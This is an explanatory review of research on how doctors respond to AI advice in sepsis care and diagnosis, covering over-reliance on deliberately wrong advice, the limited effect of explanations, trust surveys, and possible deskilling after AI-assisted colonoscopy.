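Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also report a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where the doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior or second opinion. The higher figure assumes that the colleague would have caught the error. Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, about six of them without asking anyone.

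The figures probably overstate somewhat how well doctors would spot errors in practice. The doctors were under no time pressure, the errors were extreme and so easier to spot than subtler ones, and the question about stopping the system may have made them more wary. The 29% is difficult to interpret because a doctor may have good reasons to reject a dose that other doctors consider safe.

Doctors changed their prescription in 46% of all cases after seeing the advice. Unsafe advice shifted the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe advice. One likely reason is that the unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had chosen. Counting rejections may miss some of the harm, because a doctor can refuse a dangerous dose and still prescribe more than before.

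In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had intended to stop. Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, where the nurse might also be a trusted colleague.

### What doctors did with the explanations

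The screen in the simulation also showed four explanations of each recommendation:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, in words
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five measurements that had influenced the recommendation most
- the three past patients who had influenced it most

In theory, a doctor could use such information to find out why a recommendation was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors and found little sign of this. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all the difference came from looking at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small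 to rule out a real effect. The doctors also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient significantly more often when the advice was unsafe. They probably recognised the unsafe doses from their own knowledge.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at an average of 3.2 out of 4. Their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one. A hospital that chose its software by asking staff which explanations they liked could therefore end up with ones they rarely use.

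### A pilot study with nurses and doctors

Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, studied how the AI Clinician might fit into the work of intensive care units at three London hospitals. They interviewed eight or nine doctors and nurses (the paper gives both numbers). Some participants worked through the case of a 45-year-old woman with sepsis, choosing doses at four, seven and ten hours and comparing them with the model's.

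The nurses judged the advice against the patient's target blood pressure. One could not understand why the model kept recommending a small dose of vasopressor after the patient had reached the target. Another rejected more fluid because the patient had already reached it, and a third worried about fluid overload because the patient was passing little urine. Doctors were willing to follow the advice when it matched their own view, but otherwise wanted to ask a colleague. A first-year doctor said that on a night shift, with fewer colleagues around, they would follow the model only if it agreed with them and seemed sensible.

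If staff follow advice only when they already agree with it, the advice can reassure them but can't do much to improve the doses they prescribe. It might still help indirectly by prompting a junior doctor to ask for a second opinion, provided somebody is available to give one.

The pilot also showed a mismatch between the tool and how staff divide the work. In these units, doctors prescribe a range for the vasopressor and experienced nurses adjust the dose within it. Festor and colleagues also note that intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and leave the exact dose to the nurse. The AI Clinician recommends a dose, so a hospital would have to decide whether the advice is for the nurse or the doctor, and what a nurse should do when the recommended dose falls outside the prescribed range.

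### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while using the researchers' rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician made decisions about four real patients from past records. The researchers had picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in plain text. For the third, they also saw the five measurements that most influenced which state the model assigned to the patient. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments by the model's estimate of their value and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each one.

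Compared with text alone, the list of measurements raised the clinicians' rating of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how much the AI helped their confidence by 1.08 points. The ranked treatments had similar but smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Neither display changed how often the clinicians agreed with the model. They chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time with any version of the advice, and 33% of the time without seeing it. They also rated cases as harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI.

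All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so some of the higher ratings may have come from getting used to the tool. The list of measurements showed why the model had put the patient in a certain state, but not why that state called for fluid instead of a vasopressor. One clinician rejected a recommendation because they could not see why a low level of urea, a waste product in the blood, should lead to it.

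The recordings of the clinicians' reasoning show more than the agreement rates do. Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice. It never changed their decisions, though it sometimes made them doubt themselves.
- Twelve negotiated with it. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or wait a few hours before following part of the advice.
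- Three considered it case by case, and either followed it fully or rejected it. They tended to follow it when they were unsure.
- Two trusted it and accepted at least part of the advice every time.

Seniority did not explain the pattern. Both of the clinicians who always accepted something were attending physicians.

Half of the clinicians therefore used the advice in a way that counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss. Negotiation seems a sensible response to advice that nobody can verify, because the clinician can use the parts that fit the patient. However, it produces treatments that differ from both the model's recommendation and what the clinician would have chosen alone. Evaluating the model on past records does not measure how well these combined treatments work.

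Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside before deciding. For example, they might raise the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart improved the circulation, or look at the heart with ultrasound. The model had none of this information. Several also said their trust would depend on rigorous evidence that the tool improved outcomes. Such evidence is hard to obtain because a trial can show a benefit only if the doctors in it follow the tool's advice at least some of the time.

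### Why a bare risk score was no help

Diagnosis involves less guesswork about alternative treatments, but diagnostic advice can still come at the wrong point in the doctor's work. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the Epic sepsis model at one US hospital, and found that all six had come to ignore it.

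The six clinicians complained that the sepsis score was often wrong and usually late. One emergency doctor said that relying on it would put them three to four hours behind. The clinicians could not tell why an obvious case might score lower than a doubtful one. The software listed the factors behind each score, but so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about the list.

An earlier and more accurate score would have solved only some of these problems, because the clinicians also did not know how to use the score. One said that whether it was 10% or 90% might make no difference to the decision. Zhang and colleagues divide diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The score addressed the last step, which the doctors considered their own job. They wanted more help with the earlier steps, particularly knowing which tests to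 order and when.

### SepsisLab: showing what a test would add

Zhang and colleagues then built SepsisLab, a prototype that shows a patient's risk of sepsis as a line over time. The line continues four hours into the future, and a shaded band around it shows how uncertain the prediction is. A list beside the graph shows up to five laboratory tests the patient has not had, ranked by how much each is likely to narrow the band. Clicking on a test shows how its result might change the line and the band.

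The uncertainty comes from the missing results. The software fills them in with plausible random values, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. If the predictions differ widely, the missing results matter and the band is wide. The standard deviation of the predictions, U, measures its width.

To rank a missing test i, the software draws 500 possible results for it. For each one it fills in the other missing values at random as before and calculates the new spread. The average of these spreads is Uᵢ, and the expected benefit of the test is:

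Expected reduction in uncertainty = U − Uᵢ

Suppose a patient has had neither a lactate test nor a white cell count, and the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a lactate result would reduce this to 6 points on average and a white cell count would reduce it to 11, the software puts the lactate test first.

A separate rule determines whether to recommend any tests at all. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is, where p is the predicted probability of sepsis:

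e = −p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The value is highest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The software recommends tests when e exceeds a set limit.

The model performed almost as well with a small, well-chosen share of laboratory results as with all of them. On past records, its AUROC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 when the software selected 9.6% of them to restore, and 0.90 with the full set.

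The band shows how much the prediction depends on missing results, but not whether the model itself is wrong. If the model works poorly at a new hospital, the band may be narrow even when the prediction is wrong. The test that most reduces the model's uncertainty is also not always the most useful one for the patient. For example, a doctor who would give antibiotics whatever the lactate level may gain little from measuring it.

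The same six clinicians tried the prototype for about half an hour each and liked it. They said it felt less like a competitor, and all said they would use the test recommendations. One warned against showing too much information at once. These are the opinions of a few people the researchers found through colleagues and personal referrals, and the study did not measure whether SepsisLab led to better or faster diagnoses.

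### Beyond the second opinion

Most AI tools for treating sepsis recommend a treatment as a second opinion, which the doctor can accept or reject. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that concerns about bias and a poor fit with how doctors make decisions have kept all such tools out of practice. Early models sometimes gave nonsensical advice and recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients.

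The researchers observed six intensive care teams on their rounds and then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated cases. Each doctor had AI information for three of the cases, drawn from the records of 100 similar patients. The information varied, and different kinds had different effects:

| Information on the screen | Effect on the doctors |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | None observed |
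| Features that were unusual among similar patients | Four of five doctors spent more time resolving conflicting signs of heart disease |
| A moderate risk score | Some gave a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responded |
| A difference in risk between treatments | Some chose the treatment with the better predicted outcome |
| How often past clinicians chose a treatment | Some dropped plans that few others had chosen |
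| A recommended plan | Doctors usually accepted it if it fitted their assessment; others delayed, adapted or rejected it |

Just mentioning a treatment could also affect doctors' decisions. In one case, all the AI displays mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered a diuretic and nine of them gave it. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it. A mention could help a doctor who has overlooked a good option, but it might also lead doctors to choose a poor one. Only five or six doctors saw each display for a given case, so the differences between displays are tentative.

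The doctors saw little use for AI in decisions that guidelines already cover, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspect sepsis. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. Some wanted to see the AI information only after forming their own impression.

Both this study and Zhang's suggest that doctors prefer information that supports their thinking to a direct recommendation, but a larger experiment suggests that such information may not improve their decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues reported how 228 US critical care physicians used imperfect advice. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI system's recommendations had improved on the original doctors' decisions overall,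 but did significantly worse in complex cases. Each physician made six complex decisions with one of three types of advice.

Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the advice would have led to the optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a weak recommendation helped because it prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. So a plain second opinion may be more useful than the interviews suggest, at least for specialists who can improve on it.

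The comparison with always following the advice shows that the physicians were good at correcting it, but not that they did better than they would have with no advice. What counts as "optimal" also depends on the researchers' standard, because nobody can observe how each patient would have fared under the other treatments.

### Trust at Emory

In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues asked 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta how far they would trust AI recommendations for different patients. They published the results in October 2026 in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*.

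| Type of patient | Clinicians who would trust the AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63–85% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 35–60% |
| No clear diagnosis yet, in the emergency department | 44% | 32–57% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32–57% |

The share of respondents who strongly distrusted the AI rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. Seventy-nine per cent said that understanding an AI's output increased their trust, and the same share thought that relying too heavily on AI could harm patients.

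The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them pairs of mock alerts, which suggested changing the type of intravenous fluid for certain patients with infections. Ten preferred an opt-in alert, where the order changes only if the clinician agrees. Seven preferred a recommendation with a link to the evidence.

The survey measured what clinicians said about imagined situations, and only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice. The response rate is unknown because the researchers recruited through mailing lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth. Every interviewee saw the alerts in the same order, and the two alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference people responded to. Several researchers also work on the trial that the mock alerts came from, which they acknowledge could have biased them in favour of such tools.

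Lower trust for sicker patients may be reasonable. In the October experiment, the AI system's advice was weakest in complex cases, and a wrong dose does more harm to a critically ill patient. Darla and colleagues propose testing a gradual introduction that starts with less seriously ill patients, where trust is highest. That would be safer, but experience with easy cases might not carry over to hard ones, where a trusted tool may be much less reliable.

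## Experiments with wrong advice: how far clinicians follow it

The Emory survey recorded how far clinicians said they would trust an AI tool. To see what clinicians do when a tool is wrong, researchers run experiments with cases whose diagnosis they know. Participants judge some cases alone, some with correct advice and some with deliberately wrong advice. If they do worse with the wrong advice than alone, the drop measures their over-reliance.

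In other studies, each participant judges the same case twice, before and after seeing the advice. The researchers can then count how often participants give up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

### How a higher average can hide new errors

Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases, and a tool gives the right diagnosis in 85 of them and a wrong one in 15. The doctor's correct answers might look like this:

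| | Tool right (85 cases) | Tool wrong (15 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Doctor with the tool | 78 | 4 | 82 |

Overall accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but in the 15 cases where the tool is wrong, the doctor is now right in only four, compared with 10 when working alone. If a study reported only the average, the tool would look like a success and readers would not see this drop. A hospital that relies on the doctor to catch the tool's mistakes loses more than half of that protection.

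Whether the tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. In this example the doctor gains about 21 points when the advice is right and loses 40 when it is wrong. If w is the share of cases with wrong advice:

Change in accuracy = 21 × (1 − w) − 40 × w

The result is zero when the tool is wrong in about 34% of cases (w ≈ 34%). A tool that is wrong less often improves the average, but it may still be wrong in more than 34% of cases for one group of patients, who would be better off without it.

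### The Jabbour trial

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment of this kind in *JAMA* in December 2023. They tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased model that reads chest X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations and 231 to see none.

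Each participant worked through up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Some patients had more than one of these conditions and some had none.

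The first two cases used no AI and served as the baseline. The next six included a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis; a standard model produced the scores in three cases and a biased model in the other three. In the last case, a hypothetical colleague gave correct advice. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* gives two examples of the built-in biases: one model overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients over 80, and another overestimated the chance of heart failure in patients with obesity.

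The explanation was a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the score. It appeared when the score was 50 or higher.

| What participants saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.5% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | about 64% |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and Healthcare Dive reports that this gain was not statistically significant. The biased model also reduced how often participants chose the correct treatment, from 70.3% without AI to 55.1%. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants accepting diagnoses of conditions the patients did not have.

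Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected participants to notice them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one example, in which the "pneumonia" model actually estimated age. Its heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, although pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

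In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not what the model inferred from them. A clinician might take a bright patch over the collar bone for imprecise colouring and not realise that the model was inferring the patient's age. The study included no radiologists, who might have noticed this more often, but radiologists don't usually make the treatment decisions in these cases.

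The results also give a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the benefit. The standard model without heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. A tool that worked like the standard model for four in five patients and like the biased one for the rest would therefore leave average accuracy about the same as without AI.

### Flawed advice from language models

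Language models give advice in fluent, confident prose, which might make their errors harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Several trials since 2025 have measured how physicians respond to wrong advice from a language model.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

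Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

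The 14-point gap is an average over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice had no errors, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. Part of the gap may exist because correct advice raised the other group's scores.

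Wrong advice can also change what a doctor does without changing the diagnosis, an effect that an experiment scoring only diagnoses would miss. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026) tested trainee doctors on breast images. When trainees graded an image correctly despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. The reverse, a wrong grade with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

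### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some medical language models cite their sources so that doctors can check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use such citations. Their system, CORA, retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and a language model uses them to answer the question. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

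Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. How they responded when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physicians' response | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
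| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the citations was sensible, because CORA was right far more often when its citations seemed to support its answer. No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer, but a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

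The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations seemed convincing. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated them more generously. The ratings would then partly reflect trust in the answer instead of causing it. The study had no group that saw answers without citations, which would have helped to settle this.

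CORA's figures also show why published rates of automation bias are hard to compare. Physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of the 48 decisions in which wrong advice could have misled them.

### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Experience protects doctors to some extent. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

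| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tracked only average performance might not notice that its junior staff were much more likely to be misled by the tool's errors. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was incorrect.

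Junior doctors may also have more to gain from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of the benefit. Other trials found no clear effect of experience. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in *From Tool to Teammate* that years of experience made no significant difference to physicians' scores with AI. Most of the AI's advice in that trial was good, however, and experience may matter mainly when the advice is wrong.

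Time pressure has a less consistent effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts gave up an accurate estimate for an inaccurate AI one at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6–11% found in earlier studies in other specialties. This was no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. In earlier research cited in the paper, some people relied on automation more under time pressure and others less.

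For numerical estimates like these, researchers often calculate the weight a person gives to advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They describe this as anchoring, the pull of earlier information on later judgement. A weight of about one half is reasonable when the advice is independent and as good as the expert's own estimate, but it becomes a problem if the expert gives bad advice the same weight as good advice.

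Experts who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, whereas those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence after reading the advice may therefore come from the advice itself, so a hospital can't treat that confidence as an independent check on the advice.

The evidence on workload is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues report that most human factors research links automation bias to multitasking, although it also occurs when people have only one task. None of the medical experiments described here gave participants a ward's usual workload.

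Wrong advice can also lead doctors to look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists made more errors of omission when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

### Rejecting correct advice

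Doctors also lose accuracy when they dismiss correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement over conventional resources, although the model alone scored higher than the physicians who could use it. Everett and colleagues mention poor prompting as one proposed explanation, so the physicians did not necessarily distrust the model.

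The CORA study measured more directly how often physicians reject good advice. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they did not adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). They followed wrong advice at almost the same rate, in 17 of 48 cases (35%). But because CORA was usually right, physicians lost more than three times as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice.

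Hospitals would do more good by helping doctors tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones than by encouraging them to accept more advice across the board. Doctors who deferred more often would follow more of the wrong answers as well as more of the right ones, and some wrong answers do much more harm than others.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* distinguishes trust, the belief that a system is reliable, from reliance, the actual use of its advice. What doctors say about trust can therefore differ from how they use advice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, half of 65 radiologists said they trusted a tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.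 Their scepticism may have been justified, since fewer than one in five thought the tool's false alarms were acceptably rare.

The kind of AI may also affect how much physicians trust it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports similar over-reliance on an agentic system, which works through a task in several steps, and on an ordinary reasoning model (23.9% and 27.4%). Distrust of correct output was 4.6% for the agentic system and 52.9% for the reasoning model. These figures come from physicians' rankings of the answers. The researchers counted any correct answer ranked below first as distrusted, though a physician might rank an answer second and still be willing to use it.

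### Explanations as a remedy

*Human Factors in AI-Driven Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Marzi, Karacalı Tunç and Marzi, 2026) lists the usual recommendations against automation bias and poorly calibrated trust: software should explain its advice, show its uncertainty and require a clinician to confirm, and hospitals should train their staff. The review does not test these measures, and the trials that do give mixed results.

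Explanations have the weakest record for images. Besides the Jabbour trial, the evidence includes *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The additional gain from the explanations was not statistically significant.

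Written reasoning looks more promising. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, and the researchers left GPT-4's errors in the output.

| GPT-4's output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists' agreement with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses |
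|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The list of five diagnoses did badly, although it resembles how doctors are taught to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

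The researchers attribute the success of the step-by-step reasoning to radiologists checking it for errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw a diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% if the reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so radiologists who saw the reasoning had better advice. The benefit remained in one analysis that adjusted for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. In the study of rare blood diseases, further reasoning from the model did not undo the harm from biased output.

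### Showing how reliable the advice is

Another approach is to warn the doctor when a particular answer looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families.

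Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, because the trial randomly assigned the warning and tested it against wrong advice. The trial does not show which of the signals helped.

The method works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than ChatGPT's own, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong answer, which could be worse than seeing no light. Testing the ratings on ChatGPT's own errors would show how often this happens.

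### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors might resist a wrong suggestion better if they commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. Everett and colleagues showed 70 US physicians an AI's opinion either before or after they made their own assessment. The AI was a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its own assessment with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group had scored 75% with conventional resources before seeing the AI's opinion.

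The physicians who saw the AI's advice first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. The model alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so physicians who gave its advice more weight would usually benefit. The result therefore doesn't show that deciding first is a bad safeguard. A fair test would give both groups deliberately wrong advice and compare how often they followed it.

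In the same trial, the physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers had influenced its analysis. A doctor who uses AI for a second opinion might then mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Software could avoid this by having the model complete its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

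### Training and warnings

Physicians in the Pakistan trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Sjoding told Live Science that there was still optimism about more specific training. One possibility is to let staff practise on the known errors of the tool they will use, since general lessons about AI don't cover which patients a particular model gets wrong.

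General warnings are easy to add, but these trials provide little evidence that they work. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the AI could make mistakes, so they could not measure the effect of the reminder. A permanent notice applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it might make doctors reject more of both, whereas a warning about a particular answer could help doctors tell them apart.

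### Loss of skill after using AI

The experiments above measure how advice affects the case in front of the doctor. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues investigated whether using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy when they later work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen.

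The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI. The figure in the headline of Rogelberg's *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (2025) is the relative fall, or six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100 examinations.

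The study was observational, so the fall may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the introduction of AI. Doctors who have to work faster may miss more adenomas whether or not they have used AI. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex do not capture.

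Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have got used to the software's prompts and paid less attention without them, rather than lost a skill. They might drop that habit within weeks. The researchers wrote of a possible negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". To tell a lost skill from a habit, they would need to follow the doctors for longer after removing the AI, ideally with a comparison group that had never used it.

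A hospital could look for a similar effect with sepsis alerts by measuring how quickly staff recognise sepsis during planned software outages and comparing that with how quickly staff recognise it on wards that have never had the alerts.

### What written cases leave out

Experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good tool would give in practice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group in Pakistan contained errors, as did 12 of the 40 test suggestions in the mammography study. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, in which case the experiments understate over-reliance. Staff might check a tool less on a ward where it is right for weeks at a time. Total harm could still be smaller, because staff would have fewer errors to follow.

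Participants given written cases also can't check a diagnosis they doubt by examining the patient again, ordering a test or asking a colleague, as they could on a ward. Many of the doctors in the sepsis treatment studies wanted to do this. Written cases also remove the interruptions, tiredness and other patients that could make a doctor more likely to accept the first plausible answer. It is therefore unclear whether doctors follow wrong advice more or less often in these experiments than they would on a ward.

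An online session of about an hour cannot show how trust develops over months. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins learned what to expect from TREWS by watching it with different patients, but experience doesn't always correct misplaced trust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. In those experiments, the physicians could only choose whether to give a treatment, and they had far less information about each patient than in practice.

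In most of these studies, participants saw advice on every case, and the advice was usually right. Sepsis alerts arrive during other work and are usually wrong. These differences probably explain much of the contrast between physicians who follow wrong advice in experiments and ward staff who leave alerts unanswered. The same doctor might rely too much on a language model's diagnosis and ignore a sepsis alert during a single shift.

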